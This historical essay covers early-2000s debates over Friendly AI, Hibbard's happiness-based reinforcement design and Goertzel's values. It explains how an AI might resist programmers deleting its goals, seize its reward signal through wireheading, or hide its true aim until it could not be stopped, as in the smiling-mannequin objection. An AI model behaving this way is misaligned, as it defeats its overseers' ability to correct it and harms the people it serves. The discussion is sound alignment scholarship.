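# Early-2000s rivals to the Singularity Institute's Friendly AI: human happiness, and growth, choice and joy

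## The Singularity Institute's design and the people who argued about it

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an advanced artificial intelligence designed to benefit humanity, and for the study of how to build one. He developed the idea at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that started in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Friendly AI raises the question of what a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task, should value. Between 2001 and 2004, two researchers outside the Institute published their own answers. Bill Hibbard proposed human happiness and wanted democratic governments to require AI to value it. Ben Goertzel proposed growth, choice and joy. The three argued publicly, mostly by email.

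### Asimov's laws and Joy's essay

Anyone writing on the subject in 2001 had to deal with two familiar positions, one of which came from fiction. Isaac Asimov first spelled out his Three Laws of Robotics in the 1942 story "Runaround". They forbid a robot to harm a human or stand by while one comes to harm, require it to obey human orders unless they break the first law, and let it protect itself only when doing so conflicts with neither duty. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, dismissed the laws as a literary device. He objected that they presuppose a machine with hostile wishes, which the laws then restrain. Programmers who start that way, he argued, need inhibitions to protect the original rule, then more to protect those inhibitions, and end up afraid of every gain in the machine's intelligence.

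Goertzel (2002) raised a more practical doubt, that a complex, self-organizing program might delete the moral rules its builders put in or come to interpret their terms differently. Hibbard clearly favored emotions over laws, judging by the title of a 2002 conference paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, took the other position, which was to stop. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. The article made "relinquishment", a deliberate decision not to develop such technologies, a position that others had to answer. Yudkowsky answered that no "we" exists that could carry it out. He thought that, at most, the United States and most other countries might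 adopt a policy against AI. Computing power would keep getting cheaper, and the means to build AI would pass to nations outside the agreement, then to factions, and finally to a lone hacker in a basement. As a test case, he asked to see the whole planet give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

That argument is about feasibility, not about Joy's estimate of the danger, much of which Yudkowsky shared. He counted badly designed AI among the things that could end human life. Hibbard wanted the state to regulate AI as it regulates cars and household chemicals, which people continue to make.

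### The three authors and their mailing lists

Hibbard worked on scientific visualization, or turning data into pictures, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. On his project page at the university's Space Science and Engineering Center, he calls for "collective, democratic control" over the technology of mind and lists his writings on AI from 2001 onward. The first is a three-page article in the journal *Computer Graphics*, followed in 2002 by a book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*.

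Goertzel was building AI systems himself. In 2001 he was chief technology officer of the company Webmind, and by 2002 he was working on Novamente, a program he hoped would grow into an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad ability rather than skill in one domain. At first he admired Yudkowsky's book-length design, which opens with a line from Goertzel calling it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". A year later he published an essay rejecting how the design arranged a machine's values.

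They met on two email lists. Yudkowsky ran SL4, a discussion group for futurists, and the AGI list was for discussing artificial general intelligence. Goertzel said that many of the ideas in his 2002 essay came out of SL4 discussions between 2000 and 2002 and conversations with Yudkowsky and another AI developer, Peter Voss. On 9 May 2003 Hibbard sent both lists *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), a numbered attack on the Institute's design, and Yudkowsky replied point by point in less than six hours. Much of the dispute moved that quickly. The messages are candid and often sharp, but they are first drafts of arguments, and the writers later changed their minds.

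### Hard and soft takeoff

Yudkowsky designed for a future in which he expected someone to build a "seed AI", a program that could improve its own code, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. In a hard takeoff, such a program goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes to days. In a soft takeoff, this takes years, and people have time to notice and fix mistakes.

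He thought a hard takeoff was the most likely course and the right one to plan for. He pointed out that an engineer building a toll bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. By the same logic, the designer of an AI should assume that nobody can shut the machine down, that it will soon have its own technology, and that the first version to pass human level must contain no error it cannot recover from.

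Goertzel found a hard takeoff plausible but said that nobody could estimate its speed or rule out some unforeseen limit. Hibbard instead pictured five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments and in close daily contact with huge numbers of people. His politics make most sense if AI advances slowly, because laws take time to pass and inspectors need something to inspect. Goertzel suggested during the 2003 exchange that disagreement about speed was a key point in it.

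### The 2001 design

Yudkowsky had planned a small companion piece to a longer paper on AI. On 18 April 2001, in the message *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, he reported that after eight months it had grown to twice the length of the rest of that paper. Version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* (CFAI) followed on 15 June.

The design gives the AI a single top-level goal, or supergoal, of Friendliness to humans. Everything else the AI pursues, including curiosity, self-improvement and even survival, is a subgoal and has value only so far as the AI predicts that it will serve Friendliness. Yudkowsky assumed that the initial content of Friendliness would be respect for individual will. The AI would cause no involuntary pain, death or alteration, try to prevent them, and fulfill people's requests where possible. Programmers would supply this content and teach the AI to apply it.

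He expected the programmers to get some of it wrong, so most of the work went into making the AI correctable. This is difficult when an AI holds its supergoals as certain. Suppose it has three and its programmers try to delete one. Its future self will pursue all three if it blocks them but only two if it lets them proceed, so blocking them better serves its present goals.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI treat its supergoal as a set of hypotheses about something outside itself, and the programmers' statements as evidence about it. In his example, the AI starts out 90% confident that an action is Friendly. Out of 100,000 imagined cases, the action is unFriendly in 10,000, and a programmer says so in 9,000 of those. In only 9 cases does a programmer wrongly call a Friendly action unFriendly. When a programmer says "unFriendly", the AI therefore raises the probability that the action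 is unFriendly from 10% to 9,000/9,009, or 99.9%. The AI has no motive to resist correction because it treats correction as information.

A series of comic dialogues shows what happens when the structure is missing. A programmer tells the AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it starts turning the universe into copies of the programmer. A patched version aims to make the programmer satisfied with its goals, so it proposes rewiring the programmer's brain. Only the last version asks what the instruction meant.

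The AI was eventually supposed to outgrow its teachers by studying how humans arrive at moral judgments and correcting its goals, and even its own architecture, by the same standards. To keep one team's opinions from becoming permanent, Yudkowsky divided a human being into three layers: the mental machinery that practically everyone shares, the traits that vary in strength along a bell curve, and personal beliefs and ideas. The AI's final values were to rest on the first two. He expected altruism to accumulate when summed across humanity and selfishness to cancel out, since each person's selfishness centers on someone different.

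This last step was the shakiest. Yudkowsky called his conclusion about the self-correcting philosophy "very tentative" when he wrote it, and the design never became a working program. Two years later, Yudkowsky (2003) answered Hibbard in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, calling CFAI "confessedly incomplete". He said a finished theory would have to refer only to things that physically exist, sensory information the AI receives, and computations it knows how to perform. It would also have to specify how to teach the AI. By June 2006, when he wrote *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) could not think offhand of any positive proposal in CFAI that he would still call correct, except perhaps a passage rederiving a standard result about the value of information. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other people's methods. Within five years, Yudkowsky had given up the design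 that Hibbard and Goertzel were arguing with.

### Learning from reward

CFAI had no counterpart to pleasure and pain. Hibbard's proposal and part of Goertzel's depended on one because they used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which behaviors to repeat from a signal that scores their results.

A cleaning robot, for example, might be able to either vacuum or sit still, with a dirt sensor that gives it one point whenever the floor tests clean. The robot estimates how many points each option will bring. Both estimates start at zero, and after each try the robot moves the relevant one halfway toward the points it just received. Three successful rounds of vacuuming raise that estimate to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, while the estimate for sitting still stays at zero. If the robot usually picks the option with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other, it will soon be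 vacuuming most of the time. Hibbard uses the term "reinforcement value" for what such a signal rewards or punishes, which in this case is a clean floor.

Rewards often come late. If the robot has to empty its bin at nine o'clock to be able to clean at ten, it earns nothing for the emptying at the time, and the program must work out that this step contributed to the later reward. This problem is called credit assignment. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, made it central to his account of the mind, holding that reasoning emerges from learning because of the need to solve it.

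Hibbard also insisted on grounding, which means connecting a word or value to sensory experience so that a machine can apply it. "Clean" is easy to ground with a dirt sensor, but "happy" is much harder, as Goertzel found with Novamente. The program had a component called the PleasureNode, which loosely corresponded to the pleasure signals in a brain. Goertzel could make it respond when the system created new patterns or held a diverse set of them, because a program can measure these things mathematically, but he could not make it respond to human happiness because Novamente had no way to recognize a happy human. He proposed that once the system could see and hear well enough to tell when people were happy, teachers would train it by triggering the pleasure signal by hand when happy people were present.

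Another problem is that the robot's points depend on the floor only through the sensor's reading. If tape over the sensor produces a point every time, the estimate for taping will rise just as the estimate for vacuuming did. Getting reward by seizing or altering its source is called wireheading, after Larry Niven's fiction about people with electrodes in their pleasure centers. Yudkowsky could cite a real precedent, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which was built from rules of thumb that could modify one another. Parts of the program had assigned themselves unearned value.

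His own design was meant to avoid the problem by having the AI judge a plan by its predicted effects on the outside world. A plan that changed only the internal record of success would score badly. This protection depends on the link between the supergoal and the world, which CFAI still lacked.

### What divided them

The parties disagreed over what a machine should value, how it should acquire those values, and who should decide. These questions are separate. A reader can accept Hibbard's case for public control and still think happiness is the wrong target, or like Goertzel's values but doubt that any training method would instill them.

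Hibbard wanted AI to value the long-term happiness of all humans. Goertzel wanted broad, abstract values at the top, with kindness to humans taught as one consequence of them, because he thought a human-centered goal would be unnatural for a radically nonhuman mind. Yudkowsky chose not to specify the AI's final values and left the AI to work them out from what people have in common.

Their methods followed from this. Hibbard relied on reinforcement. Goertzel would wire in whatever a young system could already measure, and train the rest. Yudkowsky would have the AI weigh its programmers' statements as evidence.

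Hibbard expected the builders of the largest machines to write in their own aims, profit for corporations and political and military power for governments, unless a public movement and the law forced them to do otherwise. Yudkowsky trusted the most capable research teams over Congress to make such decisions, but he also thought the researchers' moral opinions should carry no more weight in the finished AI than anyone else's. In 2002, Goertzel offered a list of values that he described simply as his own, and granted that people he respected would list different ones.

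## 2001 to 2002: training machines on signs of human happiness

Hibbard's column *Super-intelligent Machines* appeared in *Computer Graphics* in February 2001, two months before Yudkowsky announced CFAI. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his technology forecasts, had given a popular talk on the subject at the Siggraph 2000 graphics conference. Hibbard (2001) thought Kurzweil's estimate of about 30 years was too optimistic and expected such machines within about a century. He argued that they would have to love every human being and sketched a way to build them to do so.

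The column condensed a book he was still writing. In the online draft, *Götterdämmerung*, Hibbard (2001) compared the first superintelligence to a new god and asked whether it would destroy its makers, as free humans destroyed the Norse gods in Wagner's opera. The finished book, *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), took its three main parts from the column's headings: humans will create superintelligent machines, the machines must love all humans, and humans may want to become such machines themselves. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 interview with MIRI (the renamed Singularity Institute), Hibbard recalled that the publisher owned the copyright and charged more than $100 a copy. That may be why critics kept quoting the column.

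### A machine that knows everyone

Hibbard thought human intelligence was distributed fairly evenly, since the highest IQ on record, about 200, is only twice the average. Computers vary far more. He guessed that the largest computer in 2001 was 10,000 or 100,000 times as powerful as an average one, and he expected intelligent machines to differ as widely.

In his 2002 conference paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard proposed measuring a mind by how many people it can know well, because an IQ in the millions gives little idea of what a machine would do. Humans can know about 200 people well. He expected intelligent machines to develop in internet servers, where they would come to know billions. He also expected there to be only a few of them, because of Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of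 the number of people connected to it. A machine that knew everyone could introduce you to your ideal partner, but it could also manipulate society in ways that no human would understand, which Hibbard considered the real threat.

In October 2002, James Rogers wrote to the SL4 list about the book. He doubted that a machine would know billions of people that way, and argued that with limited resources it would store most people as slight variations on a typical human. Hibbard replied that human brains do this because of their physical limits, and that a machine without those limits would keep a detailed model of each person. Much of his proposal depends on this being right, because the machine has to know each person well enough to tell how they are doing.

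### Why Hibbard preferred values to laws

Hibbard objected to Asimov's laws because laws are ambiguous and somebody has to interpret them. In the column he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in the laws governing its behavior". In the conference paper he argued that letting the machines interpret their own laws would provide no safeguard, but that the cases would overwhelm human judges, because the machines would be dealing with problems far too complicated for a human court to follow.

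Hibbard compared a legal code for machines to expert systems, programs that work from a fixed set of hand-written rules. He considered expert systems a failed route to intelligence because no fixed set of rules covers the real world, and he thought a legal code would fail for the same reason. He argued that judging a case is itself an intelligent behavior, and that minds learn intelligent behaviors by reinforcement according to some set of values. Anyone who writes laws for a machine therefore still has to choose the values that shape how it interprets them, so Hibbard proposed choosing the values and omitting the laws.

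Rogers disputed the premise that intelligent behavior must be learned. He said programmers can write it directly, though this becomes less wise as tasks get more complex. Hibbard conceded that "cannot" might have been too absolute but insisted that he was right in practice.

The case against relying on laws alone is strong, but it is less clear that relying on values avoids the problem of loopholes. A machine rewarded for signs of human happiness has no legal text to twist, yet it can still produce those signs in ways its designers never intended. Hibbard saw one such loophole in 2001, so he refused to let the machine maximize an average.

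### From a smile to a reward

The design takes up one paragraph of the column. It starts with fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. In 2002 Hibbard wrote that this should not be difficult, and research was already under way. *A Human Touch for Machines* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2002) described a team that videotaped people showing a range of emotions and trained software to read the tapes. The software used the psychologist Paul Ekman's coding system, which divides facial movements into 44 units. Such a program learns to label expressions, but a smiling person may not be happy, and the human coders who supply the labels can misjudge this too.

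Next, engineers hard-wire what the simple machines have learned into a more capable machine as its innate values. This machine gets positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy. Hibbard compared these values to the inborn human responses to food, warmth and danger. In the cleaning robot example, the recognizer corresponds to the dirt sensor and a happy person to a clean floor.

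He called the innate values "emotions", and the one he wanted "love". He used "emotion" narrowly, to mean whatever reinforces or selects intelligent behavior, and told the SL4 list that he was following Francis Crick and Gerald Edelman, two biologists who had turned to studying the brain. In this sense, a machine loves people if their happiness is what reinforces its learning. He thought copying human emotions instead would be "suicidal", since those mostly serve the person who has them.

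A machine that responded only to the faces in front of it would merely try to please people in the moment, so Hibbard added prediction. Investors were already using learning programs to forecast securities prices, and he wrote that a machine could similarly learn to forecast human happiness and use its forecasts as values. It could do the same with measures of the quality of life, such as health and wealth.

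Hibbard expected machines to balance immediate pleasure against long-term happiness much as people do. Suppose a machine runs the household of a man who wants to spend his savings on a sports car. He would look delighted tomorrow if he bought it, but if the machine also predicts years of worry about money, it can give the purchase a negative value before he makes it.

The machines would also need an education. Humans would teach at least the first ones, which would be good students because machines that value human happiness would find it rewarding to please a teacher. Students learn new values derived from their innate ones, and they learn how to weigh one value against another. Hibbard expected the machines to learn how to handle conflicts of interest between people in this way, so he wrote that it was important for their teachers to be sane and have good will toward others. The hard-wired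 recognizer would therefore only partly determine the machines' conduct. Their teachers would have to answer some of the hardest moral questions, and Hibbard did not say who would choose the teachers.

### Consciousness as a simulator

Consciousness comes into the theory at the forecasting step. In *Why Are We Conscious?*, a poster for a conference on consciousness, Hibbard (2002) wrote that the central problem for intelligent organisms and robots is credit assignment, which means tracing a delayed reward to its cause.

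He started from Brown, Bullock and Grossberg's 1999 account of how the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, could learn to predict rewards. Their mechanism works when the delay between a signal and its reward is short and predictable, but for most of what matters in a human life, the delay is longer or less predictable.

Hibbard thought the brain gets around the delay between an action and its result by simulating events in imagination. A chess player may have to wait an hour to find out whether a sacrifice was sound, but she can imagine the move and its consequences within seconds. That delay is short enough for the known learning mechanism to work, so she can learn from moves she has not played. He considered this ability to process experiences that are not actually occurring the essential property of consciousness in humans and animals. The simplest brains can process events only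 as they happen, but at some point in evolution, he told the SL4 list, brains "break free of 'now'".

A superintelligent machine would do the same thing on a larger scale. It would simulate all of humanity, including how people affect one another, and learn from the simulation which of its behaviors lead to lasting happiness.

The 1999 work supports only the first part of this, the mechanism for short delays. Hibbard's claim that consciousness evolved to handle long delays was conjecture, and Rogers complained that the theory was full of vague terms. Hibbard also told the list that any known effective solution to credit assignment requires a simulation of the world. *Brain evolution*, a later outline, claims only that brains need simulation to solve the problem efficiently. This weaker version is easier to defend, because a learning program can pass credit backward from a late reward one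 step at a time without any model of the world, though it may need a great many trials.

The safety proposal requires a machine that can predict how people will feel, whatever the predicting part is called and whether or not the theory of consciousness is true.

Hibbard relied on the simulator in an early exchange with Yudkowsky, in December 2002. Yudkowsky had argued that a simple system driven by reinforcement would "almost instantly short out" once it could modify itself, because it would judge every change by its current goals, conclude that reinforcement could only pull it away from them, and delete the reinforcement. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky must be thinking of reinforcement learning without a world model. He said that when the system has a world model, planning and reasoning about goals emerge from the learning.

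That explains how such a machine could plan, but not why it would leave its own reward system alone. He could have given a better reply, that in his design reinforcement changes the machine's behaviors but not its innate values. Even that would not stop the machine from taking control of the reward signal.

### Safeguards in the 2001 text

Hibbard warned in the column against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average human happiness. The average goes up when unhappy people die, so a machine that maximized it could learn to let them die or even kill them. He took a mother's love for her children as his model. She values each child and puts her effort where it is most needed.

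Another risk is that a machine that loves people might want their company too much. Hibbard pointed out that some people, like Greta Garbo, want to be alone. He suggested rewarding the machine when people want to be with it, so that it would try to be good company without forcing itself on anyone. This neatly solves the problem of pestering, but it also gives a very persuasive machine a reason to make itself irresistible.

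He insisted most strongly that the machine have no values in its own interest, because humans would not understand its thoughts well enough to sort out a conflict between its interests and theirs. In 2002 he qualified this, saying that a machine that wants to serve people will inevitably come to value some things about itself, such as the accuracy of its simulations, because better predictions help it make people happy. He considered these derived interests safe because they remain subordinate to human ones.

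As with the subgoals in CFAI, the safety of a derived interest depends on the top-level value. If the recognizer identifies happiness slightly wrongly, even a machine with no ego will protect and improve itself to pursue the wrong goal.

Hibbard also thought that humans would be responsible for the machines' happiness, since it would be too dangerous to have the machines pursue it themselves. He cited *Frankenstein*, in which the creator abandons his creature to misery. He also cited the Dalai Lama's teaching that compassion and a lack of ego lead to happiness, and hoped that selfless machines would turn out to be happy.

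### People who move into machines

Kurzweil had predicted that swarms of tiny robots would connect each of the brain's 100 billion neurons to outside computers. Hibbard took this seriously and thought a human mind could use such connections to expand into a machine or copy itself into one. He thought most people would eventually want to do this because it offered an indefinite lifespan and far greater intelligence.

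He saw a serious danger in it because humans are selfish, and a selfish person with a machine's intelligence would have everyone who stayed in an ordinary body at their mercy. In the conference paper he worried even more about genetic engineering, which might produce superhuman minds sooner than computer science could. He wrote that ordinary humans would not seem much different from animals to people with IQs in the thousands.

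The roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined banishing such "Exes", or ex-humans, to space. Hibbard thought nobody could enforce that ban forever, and he did not expect society to forbid people from moving into machines either. He proposed instead that people be allowed to move only into machines with the same hard-wired love for all humans. They would bring their selfish and negative emotions with them, since otherwise they would not be themselves, and would then unlearn those emotions under "constant and irresistible negative reinforcement". He hoped society would make these terms part of the social contract, and he wondered whether computer technology might eventually produce a Buddhist paradise of unselfish people.

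It would be harder to persuade voters to accept the migration bargain than to regulate machines. A law that makes machines serve voters better requires very little of them, while the bargain requires them to let hardware remake their characters in return for a longer life. The bargain also shows that Hibbard did not object to machinery that changes what people feel, provided they agreed first, though he set no such condition for the machines that would try to make everyone else happy.

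### A political argument with a mechanism attached

The column is mainly a political argument. Hibbard wanted the public to require that intelligent machines love all humans, and he included the mechanism to show that this demand makes sense. He shared Joy's pessimism about a ban because he thought voters in democracies would not turn down the prospect of wealth without work, but he expected them to support regulation once they understood the issue.

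The conference paper covers the politics in more detail. Hibbard wrote that companies could still make money from machines that love people, since such machines would attract customers even if they pursued profit less ruthlessly. He wanted an early ban on intelligent weapons, modeled on the ban on biological weapons, but would still let the armed forces use benevolent machines for medical care and humanitarian work.

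He also explained why the public would have to act before a disaster. Movements for safer cars and chemicals began after products had hurt people, but a superintelligent machine might dominate the debate over its own regulation.

*Messages to the Future*, the last chapter of the book (Hibbard, 2002), describes the whole work as a prediction and "a call to action". In 2016 Hibbard said in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a running list of his writings and comments, that he had long thought the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones. The column is very thin as an engineering plan, but it still has to work as one at some level, because a government cannot usefully require machines to love people unless somebody knows how to build them that way.

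### What Hibbard left open

Hibbard named no learning algorithm for the recognizer or the machine that would use it. When Yudkowsky later illustrated the proposal with a story about neural networks, Hibbard objected that he had never specified them. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. The 2001 design concerns motives in that sense, but the recognizer is itself learned, so the machine's motives depend on how well an unspecified algorithm handles faces and situations unlike the ones it trained on.

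Hibbard also did not say how to combine the happiness of billions of people. His comparison with a mother rules out a plain average and suggests giving extra weight to whoever is worst off, but he gave no formula until later. Unlike a mother, who can settle quarrels among her few children in person, the machine would face disputes in which making one group happy makes another miserable. Hibbard relied on what its teachers had taught it to resolve them. He did not say how much health or wealth should count when they conflict with happiness.

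The largest gap is that Hibbard wrote as though people would stay roughly as they are while the machine learns to please them. But a machine that can simulate all of humanity can also work out how to change people, with drugs, persuasion or surgery, so that they are easier to satisfy. Looking further ahead does not prevent this, because if the change is permanent, the machine will correctly predict that the altered people will be happy for the rest of their lives. The rule against self-interest does not prevent it either, since the machine would be acting for their happiness. Hibbard came to regard this as the column's real mistake, and said so in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012).

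## May 2003: the first objections to the happiness proposal and to the Institute's design

Hibbard's critique of 9 May 2003 made four numbered points. The first started a separate argument about whether governments or programmers should choose a machine's values. The other three were technical, and Yudkowsky partly conceded them. His most damaging objection to Hibbard came on 29 May, after Hibbard had written down exactly what he meant by happiness.

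### Terms nobody had defined

Along with CFAI, the Institute published a short list of recommendations for AI builders, the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI. Hibbard complained that four of them depended on terms such as "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions". He could not find rigorous standards for these terms even in the longer documents. A wealthy organization could define the terms to suit itself and still say it had followed the Guidelines.

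Yudkowsky agreed that the definitions were missing. In the same message, he called CFAI "confessedly incomplete" and said it was alarming not to have the full specification in hand. He wrote that he had never meant the Guidelines to restrain programmers who opposed them. He was afraid instead that a well-meaning team would get the definitions wrong, and said he would be astonished if he could get the method across even to people who cooperated wholeheartedly. He said he could not currently write any guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

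That concedes more than Hibbard had asked for. If only people who do not need the Guidelines can use them safely, they give no protection against a careless project, let alone a hostile one. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, later accepted that Yudkowsky's next theory no longer relied on the undefined terms Hibbard had objected to.

### What guides the machine while it is still learning

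Hibbard's third point concerned timing. CFAI's final definition of Friendliness has the AI separate what nearly all humans share from what individuals happen to believe. Yudkowsky pictured each person's version of a shared preference as a cloud, with whatever satisfies it best near the center. The AI would overlay everyone's clouds and look for the center of the result. Hibbard objected that only a superintelligence that knew most of humanity well could do this. The AI would have to learn a great deal first, and CFAI left the values guiding that learning to the programmers, which in his view meant to their employers.

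He overstated the difficulty a little. CFAI defines the shared layer as mental machinery that at least 99% of people have, so a good sample of humanity would probably do. The AI is also supposed to respect people's wishes while it works toward the final answer. The design includes a sketch of the first lessons, in which a programmer types "You have been Friendly" after good conduct and "You have been unFriendly" after bad. When she types "Fierndly" and corrects herself, the AI can learn that her keystrokes sometimes differ from what she meant. Still, all of this guidance comes from the programmers, as Hibbard had said.

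Yudkowsky answered that a young Friendly AI should not be acting in the real world. If it had to, it might as well do what its programmer said, perhaps with a veto of its own. He would trust a programmer over an infant AI, which would probably understand humane values and the world no better than the programmer did. Hibbard agreed about limiting what young AIs could sense and do, but pointed out that an AI needs access to large numbers of humans to learn what they have in common. Books and recordings might supply some of this access, but isolating an immature AI to protect people would still deprive it of the rest of what it needs to mature.

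On 26 May, Hibbard returned to the point while defending human happiness against "universal altruism", a value some people on the list preferred. He argued that because words need grounding, a machine would understand such a phrase only after a lot of reinforcement learning, which itself requires values. Happiness avoids this circularity because engineers can train a program to recognize it in faces and voices before the program understands any language.

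The best argument for Hibbard's design is that it had a value a machine could use from the start, which the Institute's design lacked.

### Thunder and the Bayesian machine

Hibbard's fourth point was that Bayesian reasoning, which means revising probabilities as evidence comes in, is important to intelligence but insufficient. CFAI's model of a mind relies on it. He held that sensory experience and reinforcement learning are fundamental, and that reasoning grows out of learning. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was proposing a non-Bayesian form of reasoning, which he compared to a perpetual motion machine. He replied that reinforcement emerges from Bayesian reasoning, "not the other way around".

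He was referring to a worked example in CFAI. An AI with a camera and a microphone has the goal of making a loud noise. During a storm it detects that flashes of light tend to come before thunder, and it controls a computer monitor that can flash. It assigns an 80% probability to the hypothesis that flashes cause the noise, and if that is right, each flash should work 95% of the time. With the noise worth 100 points, a flash has an expected payoff of 0.80 × 0.95 × 100, or 76 points, minus 1 point for making the flash. The AI flashes the monitor, but no noise follows.

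The AI expected a noise in 76 of 100 imagined worlds. The theory is true in only 4 of the 24 silent worlds, so the first silence lowers its probability to 4/24, or about 17%. The expected payoff still justifies another try. After a second silence, the probability drops to about 1% and the expected payoff falls below 1 point, so the AI stops trying, having learned from failure without anything resembling pain.

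Hibbard replied that he had never said "non-Bayesian". He said that the passage described a Bayesian mechanism for reinforcement learning but did not show that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning, and that learning came first in the evolution of brains. The evolutionary order is weak evidence, since it does not show which ability an engineer can build from the other. Yudkowsky had been less sure five months earlier, in December 2002, when he said that planning might emerge from reinforcement, but that he doubted it and had not tried to work it out.

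Who was right about this hardly matters to the question of what a machine should value. In the thunder example, the 100 points for a loud noise are simply assumed. According to a footnote, some programmer may have set the goal as an intellectual challenge. Bayesian updating changes the AI's beliefs about how to make noise but not its desire for noise.

Hibbard then clarified that he meant the Institute had included parts of intelligence in its theory of safety. For example, the Institute recommended that the AI model the process that created it and judge whether the influences in that process were valid. Hibbard thought any sufficiently intelligent mind would do this anyway. He wanted safety work to focus on a machine's values and its teachers' character. His only requirement for the machine's learning and reasoning was that they be accurate.

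This division is too simple. Suppose an AI discovers that it has one of its goals only because of a programmer's typo. An accurate model of its history will include the typo, but the AI still needs a reason to care that it was an error. Yudkowsky's recommendation was meant to supply that reason, but it achieved little without a definition of "valid".

### Can a mind derive its own values?

Durant Schoon, another participant in the discussion, argued for the Institute's side on 14 May. He preferred an AI that could reason about why its values are what they are to one whose programmer had made them unchangeable. If someone corrupted such an AI's values, he argued, it could reconstruct them from basic principles and its knowledge of humans and the world. He added that a seed AI would eventually design its own successors. Someone would have to choose the successors' values, and at some point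 the AI would be the most capable of doing so.

Hibbard replied that "values can only be derived from other values". An AI can predict the outcomes of two value systems, but to prefer one outcome it must already value something. Schoon had also asked for assurance that the machine's values would develop "for the right reasons", and Hibbard pointed out that "right" is another value judgment. His reply is close to David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from facts alone.

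CFAI had already accepted much of this. Yudkowsky wrote there that people instinctively want a morality that could be explained to a rock, and that he did not have one. If an AI lost its entire Friendly philosophy, the record of what its programmers had said and done would not be enough to restore it, and he hoped the AI would then shut down in an orderly way. In his design, the AI would absorb a network of principles from humans and could criticize any one part using the rest. This would let it repair a damaged value, but not create values from nothing.

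Hibbard was therefore right about where values come from, but it does not follow that a machine should start with only one. A machine that starts with only recognized happiness has no other values to check it against, so it cannot notice a conflict the way an AI with many values can.

In December 2002, Yudkowsky had asked what happens if happiness turns out not to be what you really wanted, and how the design recovers from its programmers' philosophical errors. Hibbard answered, "Getting what I want makes me happy." He called recovery from errors a major issue for any design and advised approaching superintelligence slowly and carefully. His quip does not settle whether happiness is what people really want. A woman who wants her sick son to recover will be happy when he does, but she wants his recovery itself and would refuse a pill that only made her believe he had recovered.

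Schoon similarly saw happiness as a signal that a person has achieved a goal, not as a goal in itself. Hibbard accepted this description and built on it. He argued that happiness in a human brain signals that things are going well by that person's own values, so a machine that values observing that signal will serve whatever people care about, even as their values change.

This idea is elegant and answers critics who thought happiness too narrow a goal, but it works only as long as the signal follows what people care about. Schoon worried that tiny robots would flood everyone's brain with feel-good chemicals, which would break that connection. Hibbard replied that brain chemicals bring happiness only in the short term and that an intelligent AI would learn this.

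### Drugs and mannequins

Yudkowsky had challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation, and on the morning of 29 May Hibbard sent a draft. It would require any sufficiently powerful learning machine to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. Hibbard defined that value as the output of an algorithm trained by human behavior experts to recognize happiness in facial expressions, voices and body language. The draft put the recognizer from his 2001 column into legal language but left out the column's warning against averages.

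Yudkowsky replied about an hour and a half later that "euphoride", a euphoria drug, would satisfy this definition, and that so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He said the machine would appear to work as long as it was physically unable to replace humans with mannequins or calculated that it would lose the fight. He called this "a nice, invisible, silent kill".

The drug and the mannequins are separate problems. A drugged person is human and may really feel happy, so even a perfect detector would register happiness. The drug shows that people can be happy without the other things they want. The mannequins feel nothing, but the detector could mistake them for happy humans. The draft regulation says "human", but the machine would use whatever boundary the algorithm had learned from its examples, and the experts would have had no reason to include microscopic dolls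 among them. They could add dolls once somebody had thought of the problem, but they would have to anticipate every other substitute too. Yudkowsky later retold the objection with tiny smiling faces, and that version became famous.

The part about timing is the most serious, because it means that testing would not reveal the fault. A weak machine whose goal is smiling faces can get them only by curing diseases and being good company, so its designers see exactly the behavior they hoped for, without any deception by the machine. A more capable machine might also recognize that people would stop it if it revealed its goal, and therefore wait.

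### The mother and the baby

Hibbard replied the next morning that a tight loop from stimulus to response has nothing to do with intelligence. His argument again relied on the machine's ability to predict long-term effects with a model of the world. He wrote that an intelligent mind would come to equate human happiness with a loving family, enough food and shelter, exercise, freedom, a meaningful vocation and friends, and unhappiness with things such as loneliness, hunger, poor health and drug addiction. It would then act on that understanding.

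Hibbard compared AI to a baby, an analogy he had first used on 11 May, Mother's Day. He said babies love their mothers because of simple values about touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As a baby's mind develops, it connects these to a much richer set of values about the mother as a person. Hibbard expected the values of any truly intelligent AI to develop in the same way. He added that he himself was moved by a simple, grounded value, the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that it had never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

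Yudkowsky had said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would ban Hibbard's architecture as "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would make AI safe by eliminating intelligence.

### What a better model changes

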